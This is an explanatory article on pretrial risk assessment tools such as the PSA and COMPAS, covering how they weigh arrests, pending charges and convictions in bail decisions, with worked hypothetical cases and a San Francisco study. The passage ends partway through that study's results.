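# Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Use of Arrest Records in Bail Decisions

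## The bail decision and the tools used in it

Pretrial risk tools are formulas that use facts about an arrested person to estimate the likelihood of certain outcomes if a judge releases that person before trial. These are usually a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Courts in many parts of the United States use such tools in bail decisions. Most of the facts used come from the person's criminal record, and a new arrest is itself an entry in that record. Much of the argument about the tools is therefore about what an arrest is evidence of.

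The bail decision affects many people. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by Picard, Watkins and colleagues, cites a federal estimate that two out of three people in local jails in 2016 were awaiting trial and had not been convicted in the case that put them there.

### What the judge decides

Soon after an arrest, a judge or magistrate has to decide where the accused person will wait for trial. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2011) lists the options in federal court. The judge can release the person on a promise to return ("personal recognizance") or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing up front. The judge can also set conditions for release, such as a curfew, regular reporting to an agency, drug treatment or a ban on contact with the alleged victim. Otherwise, the judge can order detention until trial or a short hold of up to ten working days, which is mostly for people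 already on release, probation or parole in another case.

A federal judge who imposes conditions must choose the least restrictive set that will "reasonably assure" that the person comes back to court and that other people stay safe. These are the only two grounds for the whole bail decision. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes in *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) that the court cannot use the decision to punish the charged conduct, because it comes before any finding of guilt. State courts, which handle the great majority of criminal cases, have similar options under their own laws.

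Under money bail, the best-known condition of release, the judge sets an amount and the person goes home after paying it, or after paying a bond company a fee to guarantee it. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reports median bail amounts from the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group: $50,000 in Connecticut, $5,000 in Texas and, in Kentucky, $500 for misdemeanours and $5,000 for felonies. Someone who cannot raise the money stays in jail, even if the judge thought release was safe. Federal law forbids financial conditions that keep a person in jail this way, but many state judges are not bound by such a rule. In Connecticut, the median stay for a pretrial detainee is 42 days.

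In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge must generally decide within 48 hours of an arrest without a warrant whether the police had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Riverside County, in California, had not been counting weekends and holidays, so a person arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. The 48-hour limit applies to probable cause, but courts may settle bail at the same hearing. In federal court, a detention hearing takes place at the first appearance unless one side asks for a delay, normally of no more than five days for the defence or three for the prosecution. This early in a case, a judge may have little information beyond the police account and the person's record, which is a large part of why a quick score appeals to busy courts.

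### Danger as a ground for detention

Courts long treated bail mainly as a way to get people back for trial. In the Bail Reform Act of 1984, Congress also let federal judges detain people for being dangerous. Prosecutors can ask for a detention hearing when the charge is, for example, a crime of violence or a serious drug offence. The accused person has a right to a lawyer, and can testify, call witnesses and cross-examine prosecution witnesses. For some charges, the judge must presume that no release conditions will be enough, but the accused can try to rebut that presumption.

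Under the U.S. Code, a judge needs "clear and convincing evidence" to detain someone for dangerousness. That standard is higher than the more-likely-than-not test used in civil cases but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The statute sets no standard for flight risk, and federal courts have generally applied the more-likely-than-not test. The statute also requires judges to weigh factors including criminal history, past attendance at court, job, family ties, length of residence, and whether the person was already on probation, parole or pretrial release when arrested.

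In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the detention of defendants before trial on the ground that they are dangerous. Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and a trial judge ordered him and a co-defendant held as dangerous. An appeals court ruled that due process forbids jailing people solely to prevent future crimes. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that this kind of detention was regulation, not punishment, because Congress meant it to prevent crime by people on release, limited it to serious charges and included safeguards. He wrote that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial the "carefully limited exception". He also quoted an earlier case about juveniles, which said that "there is nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of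 future criminal conduct."

Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court specified how probable a new crime has to be before a person counts as dangerous. If a tool estimates that someone has a 10% chance of being arrested for a violent crime, the judge still has to decide whether that is high enough.

In his *Salerno* dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime, and that much of it happens at night. He argued that the majority's reasoning would allow a dusk-to-dawn curfew for everyone out of work as mere regulation. Marshall was criticizing the Court's idea of due process, but the same worry arises whenever a court restricts one person because of how similar people behave on average. The government's evidence in *Salerno* was about the two defendants in particular, and consisted largely of wiretapped conversations, plus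 the expected testimony of two witnesses. A risk score is instead evidence about how often people with comparable records went on to be arrested.

### One case, from arrest to disposition

A hypothetical case shows how an arrest creates a record. Late on a Friday night, police break up a fight outside a bar and arrest Cole, a 24-year-old man. A witness thinks he swung a bottle. At the jail, an officer takes his fingerprints and records the offence as aggravated assault, a felony. This is the booking charge, and no prosecutor has reviewed it yet.

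On Sunday morning a judge finds probable cause and reviews Cole's record, which shows one conviction for misdemeanour theft and one pending drug-possession charge. The judge releases him on condition that he stay away from the other man. On Tuesday a prosecutor watches the bar's video, sees no bottle, and files a charge of simple assault, a misdemeanour. Nine weeks later the other man has stopped answering calls, and the prosecutor drops the case. The dismissal is the disposition, the formal end of the charge. Other dispositions include a guilty plea, a conviction at trial and an acquittal.

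| Step | Who decides | What it takes | Entry in Cole's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest and booking | Police | Probable cause | Aggravated assault (felony) |
| Charge | Prosecutor | A decision that the case is worth bringing | Simple assault (misdemeanour) |
| Disposition | Prosecutor, judge or jury | For a conviction, a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt | Dismissed |

That night shows up as a violent felony in a count of Cole's arrests, but not in a count of his convictions. For nine weeks the assault is also a pending charge, which could count against him if police arrested him again.

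Suppose the court had scored Cole on that Sunday. The facts that go into the formula are its **features**, here his age, the pending drug charge and the theft conviction. The **label** is the recorded outcome that the tool's developers want to predict. Say Cole came to every hearing, but police arrested him in week five for driving on a suspended licence. His labels are "no" for a missed court date, "yes" for a new arrest and "no" for a new violent arrest. Developers gather thousands of cases like this, measure which features tend to go with which labels, and set the points accordingly.

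People care about new arrests mainly as a **proxy** for crime, a recorded quantity that stands in for one they cannot observe. If Cole also stole a phone in week three and nobody found out, he re-offended without being re-arrested, and his labels do not record the theft. The opposite error occurs when police arrest someone for a crime that person did not commit.

The **base rate** is the share of a population that has the outcome, and it depends heavily on the length of the follow-up period. Picard and colleagues followed more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. Within two years, police had re-arrested 43% of the black defendants, 34% of the Hispanic defendants and 26% of the white defendants. Weighted by group size, the overall rate was about 37%. But only 36% of the people with a new arrest had it before their original case ended, so the base rate for the pretrial period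 is roughly 0.37 × 0.36, or 13%. Someone who predicted "no new arrest before the case ends" for every defendant would have been right about 87% of the time without looking at anybody's record. A claim that a tool is "87% accurate" is therefore worth very little to a reader who doesn't know the base rate.

### From the Manhattan Bail Project to the PSA

The Manhattan Bail Project, started in 1961 by the Vera Foundation (later the Vera Institute), was the first well-known attempt to make bail decisions more systematic. Law students interviewed people before their first court appearance about their work, family, address and previous convictions. The project recommended release without money for those with strong enough ties to the city, but it did not use statistics to decide how much weight to give each factor. For a comparison group, staff withheld the recommendation from the judge. Judges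 released far more of the people whose recommendations they saw, and nearly all of those people came back to court.

Congress followed with the Bail Reform Act of 1966. Its stated purpose, preserved in the U.S. Code, was that people should not be jailed needlessly, "regardless of their financial status". The Manhattan Bail Project had set out to predict whether defendants would return to court. Once the 1984 Act and similar state laws made danger a factor in bail decisions, judges also needed a forecast of crime, which is harder to make and much harder to check.

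Statistical tools instead based the weights on past cases. Developers measured how strongly each fact was associated with a missed hearing or a new arrest, then assigned points based on the results. Virginia was using a statewide tool of this kind by the mid-2000s, and the federal courts had one by about 2010.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), created by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, followed in 2013. The *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, describes its origins. Researchers assembled 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, because the rest had incomplete data or involved people held in jail, whose behavior on release nobody could observe. They chose nine factors based on the usable cases. Software turns these factors into two scores from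 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no violence flag. It also suggests release conditions under a locally written policy. The judge may disregard all of these results, within the law.

The PSA's nine factors cover the person's age, current charge and record, and omit the Manhattan interview's questions about work, family and address. In most places, staff can complete the PSA from databases, so it is quick to use and the quality of those databases matters much more.

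New Jersey took the PSA statewide in 2017 and almost entirely stopped using money bail. A year earlier, the news organisation ProPublica had published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in Broward County, Florida, which began a long dispute over racial bias. Civil rights groups later campaigned against pretrial tools in general. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, for years a main advocate of the tools, withdrew its support. The same year, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. The bail bond industry had fought the law hard for its own reasons, so the vote is weak evidence of what Californians thought of the tools.

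### Bail policy in late 2026

The political argument has since moved to "cashless bail", a loose term for systems that release most people without requiring money. In *Taking Steps To End Cashless Bail To Protect Americans* (2025), an executive order of 25 August 2025, President Donald Trump told the Attorney General to list the places that have "substantially eliminated" cash bail for crimes that pose a clear threat to public safety. Federal agencies were then to identify funding they could suspend or end. The order does not mention risk tools, but places that replaced money bail with risk scores clearly fit its definition. According to its opening lines, pending charges and criminal history can "demonstrate a clear ongoing risk to society".

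A companion order directs officials in Washington, D.C., to seek federal charges and pretrial detention whenever possible, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Imposes Measures to End Cashless Bail* (2025). In December 2026, the D.C. Council was considering a bill that would permanently widen the presumption of detention for some charges. The ACLU of the District of Columbia objects in *INNOCENT UNTIL PROVEN GUILTY* (2026), a campaign page against the bill, that judges would have to start from the charge instead of the individual's circumstances.

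In the state elections of 3 November 2026, voters mostly favored stricter measures, approving tougher penalties and more bail restrictions in 11 states (Gilmer Mirror, *Voters back tougher crime penalties, reject marijuana rollbacks*, 2026). Indiana is the clearest example for bail. Its constitution had guaranteed bail for 175 years to everyone except people charged with murder or treason (The Conversationalist, *Bail On the Ballot*, 2026). Supporters of an amendment argued that it could prevent crime, while opponents argued that it could undermine defendants' rights (Beck, *Indiana voters face decision on bail rights in 2026 election*, 2026). It passed with 59% of the vote (107.3 WRSW, *Election update*, 2026) and will let judges hold more defendants without bail (Kelly, *Voters change Indiana's Constitution — twice*, 2026). On the same day, Tennessee voters changed their constitution's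 bail rules for several crimes by a wide margin (McGee, *Tennesseans change bail rules for several crimes with passage of Amendment 1*, 2026).

Texas has moved in the same direction by statute, with Harris County, which includes Houston, as the one large exception. A 2021 law requires people accused of violent crimes to pay cash to get out of jail, and a 2025 law narrows who can get low-cost or cashless release. In October 2026 a federal judge refused to end a 2019 settlement under which Harris County releases most people charged with misdemeanours without cash bail. The judge found that the state had waited too long to ask (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*).

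Some of these changes make risk scores less important because they tie the decision to the charge alone, like the Texas requirement of cash bail for violent crimes. Others give judges more discretion to detain people, which makes the scores more important, at least where the judge has to assess how dangerous someone is. An error in predicting violence can then keep a person in jail for months, where previously it might have led to higher bail or a stricter curfew.

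The tools are still widely used. APPR counts dozens of jurisdictions that use the PSA. Among them are Utah, New Jersey, Kentucky and Arizona, along with large cities such as Houston, Chicago, St. Louis and Phoenix. APPR supports the tool, and its list doesn't show how closely judges follow the scores or include courts that use other formulas. Some reformers also continue to support the tools. In October 2026 the R Street Institute urged states to require a validated risk tool at the earliest bail decision, to retest it periodically on the local population, and never to let it be the sole basis for detention.

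## Which parts of a criminal record the tools count

Pretrial risk tools use few facts. Ohio's has seven items, Virginia's and New York City's have eight, and the PSA has nine. Most of these facts come from the person's criminal record. As in Cole's case, some entries in a record require only probable cause, while others require a guilty plea or a trial, and the tools count the two kinds in different proportions.

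### Who creates each record

Police create the earliest entries in a criminal record when they make arrests. A **prior arrest** is any earlier arrest, whatever its outcome, so a plain count of prior arrests gives equal weight to one that led to prison and one where police arrested the wrong man and released him the next morning. Some tools also count recent arrests separately. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* (Petis, 2023) lists both prior arrests and arrests within the past year among the items in Colorado's revised tool.

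Age at first arrest depends on a single arrest, and nothing the person does later can change it. The Ohio tool, known as the ORAS-PAT, adds a point for people first arrested under 32 according to its score sheet, while its scoring guide also includes those who were exactly 32. The scoring guide in the University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pre-Trial Tool (PAT)* (2014) defines an arrest as any occasion when police took the person into custody for a misdemeanour or felony, "regardless of the final disposition". If police arrest a man by mistake at 19 and arrest him again at 50, he gets the point only because of the mistaken arrest.

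The booking charge also comes from the police. The PSA considers whether any current charge is violent, meaning that the person allegedly caused or tried to cause physical injury through force. Under the Arizona Judicial Branch's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff answer from the charges at booking and update the answer if a prosecutor later changes them. The judge may already have ruled by then, a problem that researchers have studied in San Francisco. Each jurisdiction keeps its own list of violent offences, based on a fixed definition. The Chief Probation Officers of California's *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025) forbids counties to substitute a definition from state law or local policy. The level of the charge makes no difference, so a misdemeanour assault on the list adds as many points as an attempted murder.

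A **pending charge** is an earlier accusation that no court has decided yet. The tools differ on whether this includes deferred cases, which a court puts on hold while the person completes a programme and then drops. Courts often defer cases this way. Arizona's manual treats a deferred case as pending, as does New York City, where the usual form is an "adjournment in contemplation of dismissal", but Virginia does not. The PSA counts charges that were pending at the moment of the new arrest, so the points stay even if a judge throws out the old charge a week later.

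When counting convictions, PSA staff ignore juvenile records and any conviction a court has overturned or expunged (erased from the record). They count each conviction separately, even when several come from the same case, so someone convicted of two assaults after one fight has two prior violent convictions.

A court records a failure to appear when a person misses a hearing and the court responds, usually by issuing a warrant. The PSA counts the failure even if the case was later dismissed or nothing shows that the person received the summons. It also counts the failure if the person was in hospital, although staff can tell the judge about that, but not if the person was in jail. If the person missed two cases listed for the same morning, the PSA counts two failures.

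For past incarceration, the PSA counts any single jail or prison sentence of 14 days or more, and the ORAS-PAT counts three or more sentences of any length. Neither directly counts time in jail awaiting trial, but an earlier bail decision can still raise a later score. If a man who can't raise bail spends 20 days in jail, pleads guilty to a misdemeanour, and gets a 20-day sentence with credit for time served, both tools treat that as a sentence to incarceration. If he had been released on the first night and later paid a fine, he would have only the conviction on his record.

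### The PSA's points

The PSA's formula is public. The table below combines the three points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor does not affect that output.

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | – | – | 2 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 extra |
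| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence of 14 days or more | – | 2 | – |
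| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The table has eleven factor rows instead of nine because two rows combine other factors. The next table shows how point totals convert to scores. For violence, the court sees only whether the score is at least 4, which requires at least four points.

| Score | Missing court: points | New arrest: points | Violence: points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
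| 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 4 (flag) |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 5 (flag) |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 | 6–7 (flag) |

Prior arrests appear nowhere in these tables. Someone who has been arrested ten times gets no points for those arrests if every case was dismissed. Supporters can fairly say that the PSA does not count old arrests, which is probably why people often describe it as conviction-based.

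That description is wrong, because the PSA does count accusations that are still open. A pending charge is the only factor that counts toward all three outputs, and it adds more points than any other factor on the new-arrest scale. An undecided shoplifting charge adds three points on that scale, while a past felony conviction for theft adds one, or three if it led to a sentence of at least two weeks in jail. For a 40-year-old with an otherwise clean record, one pending charge raises the score from 1 to 3. Stanford Law School (2019), in a factsheet on the PSA that its funder Arnold Ventures reviewed, notes that such charges may never end in a conviction.

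A reasonable argument for the weight is that someone with a pending charge has allegedly committed a new crime while on release, which is the behavior the tool is meant to predict. But how long a charge stays pending depends on the court as well as the accused. If one county takes two months to dismiss a weak case and another takes a year, people in the second county carry the extra points for six times as long.

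Accusations matter even more for the violence flag. Convictions can supply at most three of the seven points, one for having any conviction and two for having three or more violent ones. The flag requires four, so even a long record of violent convictions cannot raise it without a current violent charge or a pending charge of some kind. But an 18-year-old with no convictions can be flagged if booked for a violent offence while another charge is pending, with two points for the violent charge, one for being under 21 and one for the pending charge.

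The outcomes the tools predict are also accusations. Arizona's manual defines a new criminal arrest as an arrest during release for any offence that could bring jail time, and a citation or summons counts as an arrest. A new violent criminal arrest requires a charge on the violent offence list. Neither requires that the person be convicted, or even that a prosecutor take up the case.

### How researchers built the PSA

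Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp developed the PSA between 2011 and 2013. They started from nine existing datasets, which Utah State Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes in detail. Seven came from states (Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia), and two covered the federal courts and the District of Columbia. The datasets contained 1.5 million cases from 2001 to 2011, of which the team could use 746,525.

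The data covered all of Kentucky and Connecticut but only three counties in Maine. The PSA's developers chose these sources because other developers had already used them for pretrial tools, so the PSA shares some of its evidence with the older tools it replaced.

The datasets held 960 candidate factors, including prior arrests, drug use, mental health, housing and work. The developers looked for factors that predicted outcomes across jurisdictions and kept nine. When one of the nine was present, rates of missed court and new arrest were at least 5 percent higher, and the rate of new violent arrests was nearly double. The developers reported that information available only from interviews did not make the predictions more accurate. Prior arrests were among the factors they left out, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that prior arrests added little predictive value beyond convictions, pending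 charges and jail sentences.

The points come from odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with and without a factor. Suppose police re-arrest 20% of people with a pending charge and 10% of people without one. The odds are 20 to 80 (0.25) for the first group and 10 to 90 (0.11) for the second, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The developers estimated these ratios with logistic regression, a method that separates the effect of each factor from the others, and then rounded them. Rounding loses some precision, but it lets a clerk or a defence lawyer check a score by hand. The developers later tested the formula on about 500,000 cases from a different mix of jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021).

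### One person's score

Suppose police book Dana, who is 30, for assault after a fight with a neighbour. She has a pending shoplifting charge and one conviction, for misdemeanour theft four years ago, which ended in a fine. She has never missed court.

For the violence flag, the assault charge adds two points, the shoplifting charge one and the theft conviction one. The total of four raises the flag. Three of those points come from accusations that no court has decided. Without the shoplifting charge she would have three points, and without the assault charge two, neither of which is enough to raise the flag.

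Her new-arrest total is also four, with three points for the pending charge and one for the conviction, which gives a score of 3. Her missed-court total is two, with one point for each, which also gives a score of 3. Seven of her ten points across all three outputs come from undecided charges, and her only proven offence is a theft.

Cole, the 24-year-old arrested outside the bar, has the same scores because the PSA treats all ages over 22 alike. When the prosecutor reduced his charge from aggravated to simple assault, the flag would normally have stayed, since the PSA also defines simple assault as violent. The dismissal nine weeks later would have removed the points, but too late to affect any bail decision.

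A raised flag also sounds more alarming than the arrest rates justify. Stanford Law School reports that in the development data, 4.3% of people at the lowest flagged level had a new violent arrest, compared with 3.9% at the level just below it.

### From scores to a recommendation

Before a court starts using the PSA, officials must write a local policy, called a Release Conditions Matrix, that links PSA scores to release conditions, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. The matrix is usually a grid, with the missed-court score on one side and the new-arrest score on the other. Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* looks up the right cell and prints the result in a report for the judge. McLean County, Illinois, adopted the PSA in January 2016 with an earlier version of the matrix called a Decision Making Framework, according to *Validation of the PSA in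 McLean County IL* (2025).

Dana's scores put her in the table cell for 3 and 3. One county might assign text-message reminders to that cell, and another might assign weekly reporting to an officer. Each county also decides what the flag does, such as whether it moves a person up a level of supervision. Researchers can estimate how often people like Dana are arrested again, but local officials must judge how much supervision that likelihood justifies, and two counties with identical data could reasonably choose differently.

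New York City's tool leaves the current charge out of the score but uses it in the recommendation. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for past bench warrants (issued by a judge when someone misses court), recent convictions, pending cases, a short-term or missing address, and having no phone number. A matrix then combines the score with the charge to produce the recommendation, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026). For a mid-range score, the recommendation is release on recognizance if the charge is a misdemeanour and "consider all options" if it is a violent felony. The agency uses the charge at arraignment, the first court appearance, instead of the police's arrest charge. This gives prosecutors a chance to correct the charge before it affects the recommendation.

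The same scores can lead to lenient or strict recommendations, depending on the matrix. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) reports that New York's matrix, in its first four months, recommended release on recognizance for 85% of the people assessed, including about three-quarters of those charged with felonies.

### Which other tools count arrests

COMPAS, the commercial tool at the centre of the ProPublica dispute, has several scales, including a pretrial scale with eight items. One item is the number of times a person was arrested or charged with a new crime while on pretrial release. A separate Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), which includes the developer's documentation, lists the items, but only licensed users and other stakeholders can see the weights. A variant for California counts such an arrest only if it led to a conviction, so the developer evidently considered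 this a workable alternative.

The COMPAS violence scale, which the company Northpointe first built with probation and presentence cases, relies more heavily on arrests. In its manual, Northpointe (2012) describes a hypothetical 51-year-old man with five past arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences, without saying whether a court convicted him. Those arrests put him in the top tenth for history of violence, but his overall violence risk is low, in the third of ten bands, partly because he was 33 at his first arrest. If he were 25 and had been 16 at his first arrest, he would be in the eighth band with the same history of violence.

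Virginia's tool, the VPRAI, doesn't count prior arrests. Its largest item is the current charge, worth three of 14 points if it is a felony drug, theft or fraud charge (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual*, 2021). The federal courts' Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) also leaves out prior arrests. An American Bar Association article lists felony convictions, missed court dates, pending charges, and the type and level of the current charge among its inputs, along with age, education, work, home ownership and substance use.

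| Tool | Prior arrests counted | Undecided charges counted | Outcome predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS pretrial scale | Arrests or charges while on pretrial release | Pending charges, current charge | Missed court or new felony arrest |
| COMPAS violence scale | Age at first arrest, past violent arrests | Current charge left out | New offence against a person |
| ORAS-PAT (Ohio) | Age at first arrest | None | Missed court or new arrest |
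| PSA | None | Pending charge, current violent charge | Missed court, new arrest and new violent arrest, separately |
| VPRAI (Virginia) | None | Pending charge, current felony drug, theft or fraud charge | Any pretrial failure |
| PTRA (federal) | None | Pending charges, current charge | Missed court, new arrest or technical violation |
| New York City | None | Pending cases; the charge affects only the recommendation | Attendance at every hearing |

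The ORAS-PAT differs from the other tools. It counts an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, but for at most one point out of nine, and it ignores both pending and current charges. A tool that counts arrests can therefore rely less on unproven accusations than one that does not.

The developers also disagree about the current charge. The PSA gives two points for a violent one. Northpointe left it out of its violence scale because its research found that a current violent offence, unlike a history of violence, did not help predict later violence in general. It made exceptions for domestic and sexual assault, for which it recommends separate tools. Virginia's tool adds points for theft and drug charges but none for violent ones. Some of this disagreement may reflect different populations and outcomes, since people on probation differ from people just arrested, and "any pretrial failure"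 includes a missed hearing. Even so, Northpointe's finding is a reason for judges not to assume that a violent charge signals future violence.

Dana's case shows how much the choice of items matters. Suppose she has a full-time job and a phone, has lived in the same flat for ten years, uses no drugs, and is not under supervision such as probation. On the VPRAI she has four points, two for the pending charge and two for the conviction, which puts her in the second-lowest of six levels. On the ORAS-PAT she has one point, for her age at first arrest, and counts as low risk. On New York's tool she loses three points for the pending case and ends with 22 out of 25, and 89 in 100 people with that score make every court date. Only the PSA marks her as a raised risk for violence. The other three were not designed to predict violence separately, so they don't contradict the PSA, but the judge would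 start with very different information depending on the tool.

In a database kept by opponents of pretrial tools, 25% of the tools include a question about arrests. They also report that 95% of the jurisdictions in the database use a tool that counts prior arrests, current charges or pending charges. The second figure is a share of jurisdictions, not tools, so the two aren't directly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from the wider definition, which includes charges. The PSA is an arrest-based tool only under the wider definition.

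## Whether arrests without a conviction should count

Pretrial tools differ in whether they count arrests that did not lead to a conviction. The choice is partly statistical, since developers want inputs that predict well, but it also depends on whether a court may hold an unproven accusation against someone.

### The argument and its premises

The argument against counting such arrests has three premises:

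1. Police need only probable cause to arrest someone.
2. Many arrests end in dismissal or acquittal.
3. Nobody should lose their liberty over an accusation that the state has not proved.

If all three are true, a tool that adds points for unproved arrests is unjust, even if the points make it more accurate.

Probable cause is the minimum the law requires for an arrest. An officer who watches a robbery happen has far more evidence than that, while an officer who stops a man matching a vague description may have barely enough. A count of arrests therefore mixes strong evidence with weak, but the low threshold does not show that arrests are usually mistaken.

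Evidence from one city also supports the claim about dismissals, at least for serious charges. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) studied people booked into jail in San Francisco. In 29% of the cases, the booking charges triggered a rule against recommending release. In about seven in ten of those cases, the charges that ended in conviction would not have triggered it.

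However, cases end without a conviction for many reasons besides innocence. Cole's assault case ended because the other man stopped answering the phone. Prosecutors also bundle cases. For example, a person might plead guilty to a burglary from March while the prosecutor drops a theft charge from May. The theft arrest then does not lead to a conviction, though the person may have committed the theft.

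The premise about liberty is too broad. Everyone who waits in jail for trial is there on an unproved accusation, so the premise would forbid all detention before trial. Some people accept that conclusion. Critics who don't can reasonably limit the premise to accusations from cases that closed without a conviction. The state still has to prove the current charge or drop it, but it will never prove those earlier accusations, and the accused person cannot demand a trial years later to clear his name. A tool that adds points for a dismissed arrest from 2019 gives lasting effect to an accusation the state had a chance to prove and didn't.

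Pending charges are harder to classify under this narrower premise. A court will eventually decide them, but the assessment adds points for them now, and a dismissal comes too late to undo a detention order.

### What defenders of arrest records can reply

The legal reply is that the presumption of innocence does not apply to bail decisions. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court treated it as a rule about the burden of proof at trial, which does not settle the rights of people jailed before trial. In *Salerno*, the Court added that detention for dangerousness is regulation, not punishment. On this view, a bail hearing resembles a quarantine decision, in which health officials can isolate someone with a dangerous infection without showing wrongdoing and can use any evidence relevant to the danger. A judge could then consider a dismissed arrest to the extent that it helps predict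 danger.

This is a strong reply to the claim that counting arrests punishes people for them, but a weaker defence of a points system. Federal law requires clear and convincing evidence of danger, and points don't show how strong the evidence behind each arrest was. A man with five dismissed arrests would have to reargue five closed cases to show that his score is too high, probably without the police reports and in a hearing that may last a few minutes.

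Defenders can also rightly say that a dropped case does not prove innocence. Even an acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to remove reasonable doubt, and a jury that thinks the accused is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit.

Suppose, for illustration, that in 40% of dismissed cases the person did what the police alleged. A single dismissed arrest is then weak evidence of guilt. But if someone has ten dismissed arrests and the cases are independent, the chance that the person was innocent every time is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Most people who look at a long arrest record probably reason roughly this way.

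The calculation is weak because it treats the arrests as independent, when several can share one cause. The same officers may patrol the same block every night, or a hostile former partner may keep calling the police. A man who sleeps in doorways can be arrested ten times for trespassing during one long spell of homelessness. If a single cause explains all ten arrests, the last nine add almost no evidence to the first, and the chance that he was innocent throughout stays close to 60%. The calculation also doesn't measure danger, since even near-certainty that someone once shoplifted is little reason to expect violence.

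### Arrests and convictions as predictors

Arrests have some statistical advantages over convictions. There are more of them, so they distinguish between people with the same conviction record. They are also recorded immediately, while a conviction can take a year, so a 19-year-old has hardly had time to acquire any. The case for counting arrests is even stronger for violence, because witnesses to assaults, particularly assaults at home, often withdraw, and a record of violent convictions will miss those incidents.

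The PSA's developers left out prior arrests and Northpointe kept arrests for violent offenses, but neither choice shows how much arrests improve accuracy. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people of the same age with the same convictions and pending charges, and check whether those with more dismissed arrests have worse outcomes later. Comparing people with many arrests to people with few is not enough, because people with many arrests usually have more convictions too.

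Even a good result on that test would be ambiguous. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with no convictions and no pending cases, 800 have no earlier arrests and 200 have at least two dismissed arrests. During release, police re-arrest 10% of the 800 and 18% of the 200. Dismissed arrests help to predict re-arrest in this example.

Now suppose that 40% of each group commits a new crime. Police catch a quarter of the offenders in the first group, or 10% of the whole group. They catch 45% of the offenders in the second group, or 18% of the whole group, perhaps because those people live where there are more patrols. These are the same figures as above, even though the two groups offend equally often. A tool built on these data would add points for how closely police watch people.

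Convictions have the same defect in a milder form, since a conviction normally begins with an arrest. Review of the evidence by a prosecutor or court removes some of the weakest cases, but it cannot add people whom police never arrested.

The PSA counts pending charges, which narrows the practical disagreement. Someone arrested three times this spring has no convictions yet, but gets the points for a pending charge. The PSA does omit the information in closed cases that ended without a conviction.

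### The San Francisco study

Lum and colleagues instead tested the effect of unproved charges in the current case. Police officers in San Francisco choose the booking charge with almost no oversight. An officer who finds one illegal gun could book the person for three or, in an extreme example from a coauthor who has worked as a public defender, for murder. A prosecutor usually reviews the charges about 48 hours after booking, but staff prepare the PSA within 24 hours, so they use the charges the police chose.

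The city's public defender saved its clients' PSA forms during a pilot from mid-2016 to mid-2017. The researchers transcribed 2,450 scanned forms and removed duplicates, incomplete forms and those they could not match to a court case, which left 1,916 assessments. The results cover the about 1,690 assessments (88.3%) in which every charge had reached an outcome.

Under an early version of the PSA's rules, San Francisco turned scores into one of four levels of recommendation, from release with court reminders to "release not recommended". Some booking charges, such as murder, robbery and felony domestic violence, led directly to the highest level. So did extradition for the current offence, and a violent charge combined with a violence flag. Otherwise, a matrix set the level from the missed-court and new-arrest scores. The recommendation then rose by one level for certain other charges, such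 as arson or misdemeanour stalking, or if the person had a violence flag but no current violent charge.

Dana was booked for assault and had a flag, so she would have automatically received "release not recommended". Without the assault charge, the matrix would have set her level based on her two middling scores.

The researchers wrote code that reproduced these steps, and its final recommendation matched the one on the original form in 97.4% of cases. They then ran it twice for each person, once with the booking charges and once with only the charges from that arrest that ended in a guilty plea or verdict.

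| Result | With booking charges | With conviction charges only | Cases where only the booking charges produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic "release not recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% | 20.9% |
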